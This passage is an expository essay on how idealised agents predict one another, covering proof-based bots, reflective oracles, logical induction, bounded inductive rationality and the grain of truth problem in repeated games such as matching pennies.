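FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, though it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger logical system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues also looked for a sense in which one such program could be the best, but ran into several obstacles, which they compare to earlier impossibility results for Turing machines that can read each other's code.

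Being predictable helps these programs because FairBot defects against anything it can't prove will cooperate. A commenter on habryka's post gives a similar example from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent could easily outthink the predictor. The agent does better by keeping its reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow, so that the predictor fills the box.

The problem returns when one program's goal is to differ from the other. Suppose two programs play matching pennies by searching for proofs about each other, with Row winning if the pennies match and Column winning if they differ. Row shows heads if it can prove that Column will show heads, and otherwise tails. Column shows heads if it can prove that Row will show tails, and otherwise tails. To prove that Row will show tails, Column would have to prove that Row's search fails. That would amount to proving that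 arithmetic is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. Column therefore finds no proof and shows tails. Row also finds no proof and shows tails, so it wins without having predicted Column's choice.

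## Reflective oracles

A program like Contrarian defeats any predictor that it can consult and that always gives a definite answer. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical predictor that may answer borderline questions at random, which is enough to remove the contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses it to describe ideal agents that reason about a world containing agents as powerful as themselves.

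Earlier models of an ideal agent could not do this. The best known is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, so none of the environments it considers can contain another AIXI. Extra computing power does not solve this problem. A machine with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program halts, can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines with halting oracles.

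Game theory avoids the problem by treating players as special. A game's description lists the players, and the theory assigns each a mixed strategy without specifying the process that produces it. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds, so that an agent could predict an opponent the same way it predicts anything else.

### What the oracle has to get right

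Let O(M, *p*) stand for the question "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" For now, suppose M always finishes and outputs 0 or 1. M may toss coins, and it may consult the oracle too. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it must follow three rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle always answers 0.
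- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, with any probability.

An oracle is reflective if its answers follow these rules when M runs with that same oracle. Each call uses fresh randomness, so the answers are independent even when the question is the same.

Suppose M tosses a fair coin and outputs 1 for heads. Then O(M, 0.4) is always 1 and O(M, 0.6) is always 0, but O(M, 0.5) can be anything. A program can find M's probability to any precision by querying thresholds that are closer and closer together, but it can't confirm the exact value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) identifies this small gap in what a program can learn as the reason diagonalization fails.

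### The program that contradicts the oracle

The program M = 1 − O(M, ½) queries the oracle on whether M is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

1. Suppose *x* is more than ½. Then M outputs 1 with probability less than ½, so the oracle must always answer 0. That makes *x* equal to 0, which contradicts the assumption.
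2. Suppose *x* is less than ½. Then M outputs 1 with probability more than ½, so the oracle must always answer 1. That makes *x* equal to 1, another contradiction.
3. Suppose *x* is exactly ½. Then M outputs 1 with probability ½, the question is borderline, and the oracle may answer 1 half the time.

So the oracle has to answer with a fair coin toss. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this holds for every reflective oracle. Only a probability of ½ keeps this program on the borderline, although the third rule seems to allow any probability.

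The probability with which the oracle must answer 1 depends on the program. If M outputs the opposite of O(M, 0.8), the oracle must answer 1 exactly 20 per cent of the time, so that M outputs 1 exactly 80 per cent of the time. If M asks O(M, ½) twice and outputs 1 only when both answers are 0, the oracle must answer 1 about 29 per cent of the time. Each answer is then 0 about 71 per cent of the time, and both are 0 about half the time, since 0.71 squared is about ½.

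M can't break the oracle by collecting more answers either. Suppose it asks the same question 1,001 times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer. If the oracle answers at random with equal odds each time, the majority is equally likely to go either way, so M again outputs 1 half the time. However often M asks, its chance of outputting 1 changes continuously with *x*.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

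A full oracle has to satisfy infinitely many conditions like these at once, because a program can query the oracle about another program that queries it about the first. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists with an argument much like Nash's. They list the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. They then treat this infinite list as a single point and give a rule for revising it.

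If the program's listed probability is higher than *p*, the revised probability of answering 1 is 1. If it is lower, the revised probability is 0. If the two are equal, the revised probability can be any number from 0 to 1.

We revise a program's probability by following the program for one step. After an ordinary step, the new value is the listed probability of the program in its new state. If the step is a coin toss or a call to the oracle, the new value is the average of the listed probabilities of the two possible continuations, weighted by the chance of each. If the program halts, the new value is 1 or 0, according to its output.

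A fixed point is a list of answers that is one of its own permitted revisions. Its answers are correct about programs that use those same answers, so the list describes a reflective oracle.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee this fixed point, because a revised answer jumps from 0 to 1 as a program's probability passes *p*. The sudden election had no accurate forecast because of a similar jump. Kakutani's theorem applies to rules that permit a set of results at each point. Each set must contain at least one result and the average of any two of its members. If a series of points and their permitted revisions both approach limits, the limiting revision must be permitted at the limiting point. Allowing every number from 0 to 1 at the threshold fills in the jump and meets these conditions. Since the list is infinite, the proof uses a version of the theorem for infinitely many dimensions.

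Best responses in a game behave the same way. In matching pennies, Row's best response jumps from tails to heads as Column's chance of heads passes ½, and at exactly ½ every mixture is a best response. This is why Nash's first published proof, in 1950, used Kakutani's theorem.

The same fixed point also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle answers as if the program output 1 with some definite probability between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Different reflective oracles can use different probabilities within that range.

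### From one question to an equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues built an agent that needs to ask the oracle only one question. It follows CDT, chooses between actions 0 and 1, and assigns utilities from 0 to 1. It also has a program that returns the outcome of either action. It can't compare the actions by running that program, because the world may contain other agents that do the same, and then none of them would ever finish.

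Instead, the agent describes a program E that would work out both outcomes and then toss a biased coin:

probability that E outputs 1 = ½ + ½ × (expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0)

The agent takes whichever action O(E, ½) returns. If action 1 is better, E outputs 1 with probability above ½, so the oracle answers 1. If action 0 is better, the oracle answers 0, and if the two tie, either answer is fine. Suppose action 0 brings $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 brings $15, with a utility of 0.75. E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions can compare two of them, then compare the better one with a third, and so on. Because the agent only calls the oracle and never runs E, it always finishes, and other agents can safely include it in their own calculations.

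Suppose two such agents play matching pennies, with a utility of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and action 1 is heads. If Column shows heads with probability *c*, heads is worth *c* to Row and tails is worth 1 − *c*, so Row's program E outputs 1 with probability exactly *c*. In effect, Row asks whether Column is more likely than not to show heads, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. By the same calculation, Column asks whether Row is more likely than not to show tails, and shows heads if the answer is yes.

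As in the ordinary game, the only consistent result is that each agent shows heads half the time. All the randomness comes from the oracle's borderline answers, not from the agents. The two proof-searching programs described earlier tried to answer essentially the same questions within a system of logic, but both searches failed and Row won every time.

The general theorem covers any game with finitely many of these agents. Their probabilities of taking action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on the questions that the agents ask. This is because "answer 1 if action 1 is better" is also the condition for playing a best response. For any Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are rational numbers, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to games with many rounds, showing that each player's strategy is optimal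 even after moves that nobody makes.

Fallenstein and colleagues also showed how to get oracle answers from equilibria. They start with a finite set of questions about programs, where each program asks a limited number of questions, all from the same set, and construct a game whose equilibria give the answers. For the self-contradicting program, the game has three players. The first can take a sure payoff of ½ or bet that the second will play 0, for a payoff of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The second and third play a version of matching pennies that forces the second to play 1 exactly as often as the first bets. In the only equilibrium, the first player bets half the time. The oracle's answers also reveal an equilibrium of any finite game, so computing those answers is at least as hard as finding equilibria, for which no fast general method is known.

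The construction assumes a program that returns the outcome of each action, including the action the agent won't take. Demski and Garrabrant show how badly an agent can go wrong when it has to work out these outcomes itself. Their example is a program that can take $5 or $10 and decides by searching for proofs about what would follow from each choice. If it searches for long enough, it proves that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the program does take the $5, which makes "it takes the $10" false, and in logic anything follows from a false statement. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this error only because their designer supplies the consequences of both actions.

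### Approximable but not computable

Kakutani's theorem guarantees a fixed point without showing how to find one. Leike and colleagues described a program that approximates a reflective oracle in the limit. For every question, it prints a series of estimates of the probability that the oracle answers 1. The estimates approach the correct value, but you can never tell how close the current one is.

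The program numbers all possible questions. At stage *k*, it assigns probabilities to the answers to the first *k* questions, using only multiples of 1/2^*k*. It then runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps each, treats unfinished ones as having no output yet, and checks whether any answer already breaks a rule. If none does, it moves on to stage *k* + 1 and refines the probabilities slightly. If every refinement breaks a rule, it goes back and tries other probabilities.

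Each stage has only finitely many possibilities, and a true reflective oracle, rounded to the permitted multiples, passes every check. So the search revises its choice at each stage only finitely many times and then keeps it.

No program can calculate a reflective oracle's probabilities to a chosen accuracy. If one could get within ⅓ of the true value, you could write a program that calculates the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether this very program is more likely than not to output 1. The program outputs 0 if the result is above ½ and 1 otherwise. Because it involves no randomness, it always gives the same output, and the oracle must always answer correctly. The oracle's probability of answering 1 is therefore either 0 or 1, and an accuracy of ⅓ is enough to tell which. The program then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. The earlier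 program M avoided this because it received only a toss of the oracle's coin, not the coin's bias.

Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that no single program can use every reflective oracle to decide which programs halt. This is surprising because a reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output. But it can answer randomly and assign outputs to programs that never finish, so its answers need not reveal whether a program halts.

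These results originally covered only programs that output 0 or 1. Wyeth and colleagues extended them to any finite set of symbols, so that a single symbol can stand for an action or an observation. Each question now includes a symbol as well as a program and a threshold, and the symbol probabilities implied by the oracle's answers must add up to 1. Some of these oracles can also be approximated in the limit.

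Reflective oracles also let an ideal predictor be part of the world it predicts. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses, combines a large class of hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. In general, no ordinary program can calculate its forecasts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that adding a deterministic oracle doesn't help, because the best predictor for the larger class of hypotheses needs more power than that oracle provides. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class of hypotheses it considers, so other hypotheses can use its forecasts.

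Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn the predictable part of a sequence even if the rest follows no computable rule. For example, it can learn that every second bit repeats the one before, whatever the other bits are. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this, although a rescaled version succeeds.

### Which equilibrium, and whose coin?

Many games have several equilibria, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't single out any of them. In the earlier example, you and a friend each choose between two parties, and meeting at A is worth 3 to each of you while meeting at B is worth 2. With some reflective oracles you both go to A, and with others you both go to B. There are also oracles with which each of you independently goes to A 40 per cent of the time, which is also an equilibrium but is worth only 1.2 to each of you. In the game where two players make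 demands on $10, any two demands that add up to exactly $10 form an equilibrium, so the choice of oracle can determine whether you get $9 or $1.

Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know, and they limit their claim that equilibria arise naturally to cases where it is natural to give every player the same oracle. This is a large assumption because a shared oracle settles which equilibrium the players will use before the game begins, and agreeing on an equilibrium is often the hardest part of a coordination problem.

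The agents also defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even against exact copies of themselves. When an agent evaluates an action, it changes only its own move and leaves the copy's program as it is. Defecting then gives the agent more utility whatever the copy does, so the oracle always returns "defect".

This comes from the agents' decision theory, and agents with a different decision theory can use the same kind of oracle to reach cooperation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) designed agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, as in evidential decision theory. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. If the agent assigns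 probability *s* to the other player making the same choice as it does, it expects 3*s* from cooperating and 4 − 3*s* from defecting, so it should cooperate if *s* is more than ⅔.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours beliefs of this kind, because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. They prove that their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, as long as those beliefs give some weight to the truth. But this is a weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium, because the agents may be wrong about how similar they are.

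It also matters that the oracle's coin tosses are independent. Suppose Death and the man in Death in Damascus both use the oracle. Death asks where the man will go, but the man's own call to the oracle is a separate coin toss, so Death finds him only half the time and his expected utility is −5, as in Skyrms's model of deliberation. If Death could see the answer the man actually receives, the man would always die, and his expected utility would be −10. Fallenstein and colleagues rule this out by assuming that separate calls are independent. Their theorem therefore explains how players who can predict one another's probabilities can still be in equilibrium, but it doesn't help the man if Death can foresee the toss.

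### Logical induction

Real programs don't have access to a reflective oracle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable by a reasonably fast program makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if fast programs can't predict distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as *n* grows.

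Garrabrant and colleagues test this with one statement for each day *n*: "On day *n*, the price of this statement is below 80 cents." If the prices kept settling around 60 cents, the statements would all be true, and a trader who bought every share would make 40 cents each time. If they kept settling around 90 cents, the statements would all be false, and a trader who sold shares would make 90 cents each time. Neither trader can profit forever, so the price must approach 80 cents.

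The paper compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are in the following claim: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, your confidence in this claim will be below 80 per cent." If you become sure that the claim is true, your confidence rises above 80 per cent and the claim becomes false. If you become sure that it is false, your confidence drops below 80 per cent and the claim becomes true. By ten o'clock, your confidence should be so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

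A reflective oracle's answer to the matching program, 1 − O(M, 0.8), also leads to a probability of exactly 80 per cent, but the output is random, whereas a logical inductor involves no random choice. Each day's price is a definite number, so each statement is either true or false, and anyone with enough computing power can check which, but the traders can't work it out in time. They also can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, because the rules require their trades to change continuously with the price. This requirement has the same role as the voters' gradual reaction in the election that had an accurate forecast.

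Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. It also produces beliefs, not decisions. The obvious way to make decisions with it is to choose the action with the highest expected utility according to its probabilities, but this has the same problem as the program choosing between $5 and $10. If the agent never takes an action, it gets no evidence that could correct a false belief about that action. The agent can avoid this by sometimes acting at random, but then it again needs a coin flip that nobody can predict.

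### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets out a standard for decisions that doesn't require randomizing. The paper illustrates it with a simplified version of the Adversarial Offer, in which an agent chooses between a sure payoff of ½ and a risky option. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure payoff in this problem, and 0 if the program chooses the risky option. A deterministic agent that knew every mathematical fact would know its own choice, and whichever option it chose, the other would be worth more.

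Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that an agent faces an endless series of decisions. Before each one, it estimates the reward it will get and considers a set of hypotheses, each recommending an option and promising a reward. The agent is rational, in their sense, if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed the rewards it receives on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may reject that hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further short of the total promised.

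In the simplified offer, following the hypothesis "take the sure payoff and expect ½" always yields the ½ it predicts. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, so the agent's own estimate must eventually stay at ½ or more. Its average reward must then be at least ½. The risky option gives 0 every time the agent takes it, so the agent must take the sure payoff in almost every round. The hypothesis "take the risky option and expect 1" overestimates the reward by 1 each time the agent tests it, so the agent must test it less and less often.

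An agent can meet the standard by holding an auction before each decision. The hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, but none can bid more than its current wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses do. If it needed the same time or less, the set would include a hypothesis that always promises 1 and recommends something other than what the agent is about to do, so the agent would never test it. Diagonalization therefore limits the agent's speed but doesn't rule out such an agent.

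The oracle-based agent solves the simplified offer differently. If the payoff depends on a separate run of its program, it takes the risky option half the time, which makes both options worth ½. If the payoff depends on its actual choice, the risky option earns nothing, so the same behaviour earns only ¼ on average. The learner eventually earns ½ without using a coin.

A causal decision theorist could object that the learner makes a mistake every time it takes the sure payoff, since the risky option would have paid 1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave rewards for untaken options undefined, and they argue that judging agents by such rewards can give bad advice. Suppose an agent takes option A with probability *p*. A pays ¼ + *p*/2, and B always pays *p*/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A earns ¾, but B would have paid it 1. An agent that always takes B earns only ¼, but A would have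 paid it no more. An agent that wants to minimize regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best option would have paid, should therefore always take B, even though it would earn more by always taking A.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that most artificial agents could in practice toss a coin whose result nobody can predict. To predict it, an adversary would need the agent's code, the exact state of its random number generator and any outside input it uses, such as video. But they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on agents being unpredictable.

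Their standard permits even more outcomes than a reflective oracle does when agents play each other. They prove that two agents who satisfy it can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a single definite action. Two such agents can therefore learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each cares only about the current round. But in matching pennies, any definite action can lose, so the theorem also allows a pair in which Row keeps winning about nine rounds in ten.

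## Learning against an opponent who is also learning

Players of matching pennies cannot settle on heads or tails by reasoning alone, but if they play repeatedly, they can also learn from experience. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that experience can bring rational players to an equilibrium if their initial beliefs meet one condition.

In their setting, two players repeat a game forever. Each sees every move and knows her own payoffs, but doesn't know the other player's strategy, meaning the other's plan for the whole repeated game. She starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the strategies the other might be using. She updates it by Bayes' rule after every round and always plays a best response to it. Her belief contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the other player's actual strategy.

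If both beliefs contain a grain of truth, each player's forecasts eventually become about as good as if she knew the other's strategy. Against someone who tosses a fair coin, for example, she comes to expect heads with a probability close to ½, though she still can't predict any particular toss. Both players are then choosing best responses to nearly correct forecasts, which is close to the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues cite a result that explains why a tiny grain is enough. The total error in a Bayesian's forecasts over all rounds has an upper bound proportional to the logarithm of 1/*w*, where *w* is the probability she first gave to the truth. Lowering *w* from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles that bound.

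The survey article *Belief Learning* adds some qualifications. The players approach an equilibrium of the repeated game, which usually has a great many equilibria when the players are patient. They also learn only about situations that arise, so a player may stay wrong forever about how the other would respond to a move she never makes.

Leike and colleagues give an example in which the condition holds. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player is sure that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or forever, but will defect permanently once anyone defects. The best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and to defect from then on. The other player considered this strategy possible, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. The players end up cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if each also considers it possible that the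 other copies its opponent's last move, their best responses are no longer among the strategies they consider.

### Two players who each expect a coin

In matching pennies, a natural belief fails the condition. Suppose each player is certain that the other chooses by tossing the same coin every round, but thinks the coin could have any bias. Row's best response is to show the face she thinks Column is more likely to show, based on how often he has shown each. Column predicts Row's choice in the same way and shows the opposite face. Game theorists call this fictitious play.

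In the table, Row starts as if she had seen 1.5 heads and 2 tails from Column, and Column starts as if he had seen 2 heads and 1.5 tails from Row. The half counts prevent ties. The table lists the tallies at the start of each stretch of rounds.

| Rounds | Row's tally of Column (heads, tails) | Column's tally of Row (heads, tails) | Row shows | Column shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 2 | 2, 1.5 | tails | tails | Row |
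| 2–3 | 1.5, 3 | 2, 2.5 | tails | heads | Column |
| 4–6 | 3.5, 3 | 2, 4.5 | heads | heads | Row |
| 7–10 | 6.5, 3 | 5, 4.5 | heads | tails | Column |
| 11–15 | 6.5, 7 | 9, 4.5 | tails | tails | Row |
| 16–21 | 6.5, 12 | 9, 9.5 | tails | heads | Column |

Each stretch lasts one round longer than the one before, and the cycle never ends. In the long run, each player shows heads half the time, so their totals match the equilibrium. But neither ever randomizes, although each is sure that the other does. Before round 20, for example, Row thinks there is a 47 per cent chance that Column will show heads, when Column is certain to.

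Considering more strategies is the natural remedy, but it makes the best responses more complicated too. *Belief Learning* notes that if each player allows for any strategy that depends on the last *k* rounds, a best response has to remember more than *k* rounds. Column could add Row's new strategy to the ones he considers, but that would change his own best response, which Row would then have to add, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues say the players need a fixed point, a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

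Some sets meet this requirement trivially. For example, two players who are certain of each other's equilibrium strategies from the start have a grain of truth but nothing to learn. The set of all possible strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for any belief to give each member a positive probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set between these extremes that meets the requirement.

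### Every definite strategy has an evil twin

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) extends Nachbar's 1997 result to show that three reasonable requirements conflict in many repeated games. The requirements apply to two sets of strategies, one for each player. We can think of each set as the strategies that the player's opponent considers possible.

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from these sets, each learns to forecast the other, with significant errors in only a vanishing share of rounds.
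- **Diversity.** The sets include simple variations on their members. If Row's set contains a definite strategy, meaning one without randomness, Column's set contains one that works out Row's move in the same way and then shows the opposite face. If a set contains a randomizing strategy, it also contains a definite one that only makes moves to which the randomizing strategy gives at least some minimum probability.
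- **Consistency.** Each player's own set contains a best response to her belief, or at least strategies as close to a best response as you like.

Many natural sets of strategies satisfy diversity, including all strategies with a memory of *k* rounds and all strategies that a computer program can play, with or without randomization.

Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. Whichever definite strategy Row picks from her set, Column can work out each move and show the other face. Nachbar calls this counter-strategy an evil twin. Diversity puts the twin in Column's set, and learnability means that Row would learn to forecast it if she faced it. She would then expect to lose a penny every round if she kept to her strategy, but to break even on average if she tossed a coin. A best response must remain one as her belief changes, so her original strategy wasn't a best response.

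Randomizing doesn't help Row. A randomizing strategy can be a best response only if all the moves it mixes are equally good. A definite strategy that picks only from those moves would then be a best response too, but its evil twin rules that out. So Row's set contains no best response, and consistency fails. This is the same diagonalization as before, with Column in the role of Contrarian.

The 1997 paper had left largely open whether players could avoid the problem by both randomizing and accepting slightly less than the best response. The later paper shows that they can't if the shortfall they accept is small enough. For players of any patience, the theorem covers games in which an opponent can hurt a player more by foreseeing her exact move than by choosing a mixture of moves and letting her respond to it. These include rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games. The Prisoner's Dilemma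 is not among them, because a sufficiently impatient player can always defect, whatever she believes.

The theorem limits which beliefs players can have, but it doesn't show that they must fail to reach equilibrium. *Belief Learning* points out that a version of fictitious play with slightly imperfect responses approaches near-equilibrium play in every zero-sum game, although the players' beliefs about each other are still wrong. Norman (2022) argues that learnability is too strong a requirement, since convergence requires players to learn only optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. He shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in a class of games that includes coordination games.

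Players who try to deduce an equilibrium before a single game face a similar obstacle. *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology* (Zambrano, 2004) replaces strategies with decision rules, which turn a player's beliefs into an action. If the set of rules that players consider possible is diverse enough and leaves room for accurate inference, it excludes the rational rules. Two firms might each be certain, and right, about the other's output, and so choose the equilibrium quantities, but be wrong about how the other made its decision.

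### Payoffs that the other player can't see

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a result that doesn't depend on what players initially believe or how they learn. In their example, the players of matching pennies win treats instead of money. Column buys Row an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails, and Row buys Column a Coke or a bag of chips if the coins differ. Neither knows how much the other enjoys each treat. The theorem has four premises:

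- The players are perfectly rational. At every point they choose exactly the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given their forecasts, and they may be patient or impatient.
- Before the first round, chance changes every payoff by a small amount drawn from a continuous range. The payoffs then stay fixed.
- Each player knows the range but only her own payoffs, and she learns about the other player only from his moves.
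- Without those changes, the game would be a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium mixes all the actions.

If the range is small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to forecast the other, and play never comes close to equilibrium. Even in the long run, the forecasts differ substantially from the true probabilities in a positive fraction of rounds.

The argument is simplest when players care only about the current round. Since matching pennies has no equilibrium in definite moves, both players can forecast well only if at least one of them randomizes. But a perfectly rational player randomizes only if she expects heads and tails to be worth exactly the same to her. Suppose Row gets 1.01 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and −1 for failing to match. She is indifferent only if she thinks Column will show heads with probability exactly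 2/4.01, or about 49.9 per cent.

Her forecast depends only on the moves so far, and only finitely many sequences of moves are possible by any given round, so she has only countably many possible forecasts. The chance that a payoff from a continuous range makes her exactly indifferent between her moves under one of those forecasts is zero, so she never randomizes. Column never randomizes either, so at least one of them must be forecasting badly.

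The proof is longer for patient players, because they might follow intricate patterns without randomizing. The game is almost zero-sum, and each player can guarantee herself roughly 0 by tossing a coin, so neither can expect to gain much if both forecast well. But if one player's next move were nearly certain, the other could gain by exploiting it. Both must therefore randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires exact ties.

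*Belief Learning* connects this result with Harsanyi's account of mixed strategies, in which private differences in payoffs make definite choices look random. Each player gradually learns about the other's payoffs, but never enough to be certain of the other's next move. An outsider who knows the payoffs but not how the players turn them into choices may therefore see what looks like equilibrium play, even though the players never randomize.

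Perfect rationality is the easiest premise to give up. A player willing to lose a millionth of a penny could randomize whenever heads and tails were almost equally good, and the argument about exact ties would no longer apply.

### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues proposed a solution to the grain of truth problem in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended it in 2025. Their solution uses a set of strategies that contains every strategy a program can play with the help of coin tosses and a reflective oracle, including every strategy an ordinary program can play.

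A player can forecast an unknown opponent by mixing all the strategies in the set, giving each some weight. Because the oracle assigns outputs to programs that never finish, the set contains a strategy that can serve as this mixture. The set also contains a best response to the resulting forecast, since a program can use the oracle to compare actions. Players who reason this way always have a grain of truth about each other.

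If the players know the game they are repeating, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that, with probability one, play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing each face about half the time. This is surprising, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. Leike and colleagues had suggested this result without proving it.

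When players don't know the game, or even that there are other players, a grain of truth is not enough. Suppose pressing a blue button gives a reward of 1 every round. A player thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that pressing a red button would end all her rewards forever, and a 1 per cent chance that it would give a reward of 2 every round. She will always press blue, so she will never find out whether red is better.

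Thompson sampling solves this by making agents explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current confidence in that hypothesis, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The player with the two buttons would press red about once in every hundred picks. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players use Thompson sampling over a set of this kind, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each player is within that margin of a best response approaches one. This holds in any computable game, even one that never repeats a situation.

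The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it compares an agent's prospects only with the best it could still achieve from its current position. If the red button really ends all rewards, an agent that has pressed it satisfies the guarantee, because it can no longer do any better.

Wyeth and colleagues explain that their set avoids Nachbar's theorem because it doesn't contain a definite counterpart for every randomizing strategy. The set does satisfy learnability and consistency, and it contains the variations that swap one action for another. Suppose we number all the programs, and a strategy in round *t* queries the oracle for program *t*'s next action and then does the opposite. Any definite strategy in the set comes from some program, say number 500, and in round 500 the first strategy is certain to do something different. Diagonalization like this usually rules out a solution,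 but here it makes one possible, because the first strategy has no definite counterpart and Nachbar's argument therefore can't supply an evil twin.

Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply to their set because the theorem assumes that payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range. Computable payoffs can't be drawn this way, since there are only countably many of them. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value, because it affects the exact probabilities in the players' forecasts.

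All the players must still use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though they speculate that it may suit people who share a culture or the parts of a single mind. Nachbar had concluded that players can satisfy learnability and consistency only if their beliefs already have some kind of equilibrium built into them. The shared oracle seems to provide that equilibrium here, so the players don't reach it through experience alone. The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* suggests another possible solution, infra-Bayesianism, which allows agents to have partial models.

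### Agents that also predict themselves

An agent can be uncertain about its own future choices as well as others'. Self-AIXI, a 2023 design, predicts its own later actions instead of planning every step, and chooses the action that looks best given that prediction. Its designers assumed that the agent's real strategy is among those it considers possible for itself, but they didn't construct a set of strategies where this holds. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the strategies available with a reflective oracle form such a set.

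Meulemans and colleagues go further by dropping the division between agent and environment. Their agents consider whole universes that include the agent itself, and an agent has a grain of truth if it gives some weight to the real universe. For this they define the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that makes consistent predictions about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that it exists and offer it as an alternative to the reflective oracle.

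These agents treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose, and they may be wrong about how similar they are. Under further conditions, they approach an equilibrium that reflects their true similarities.

### Reinforcement learners and predictors

Practical systems usually learn more simply. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates the future reward from each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies what happens when rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and finds that careful driving works better. If such cars then always drive carefully, other drivers may learn this and cut in front of them more often, which makes careful driving slower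 and less safe.

Bell and colleagues proved that a learner of this kind can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that uses only actions that are best given that the learner follows that policy. The proof assumes that the learner eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates, and that those estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If another action were better, its estimate would eventually be the higher one, and the learner would change its policy.

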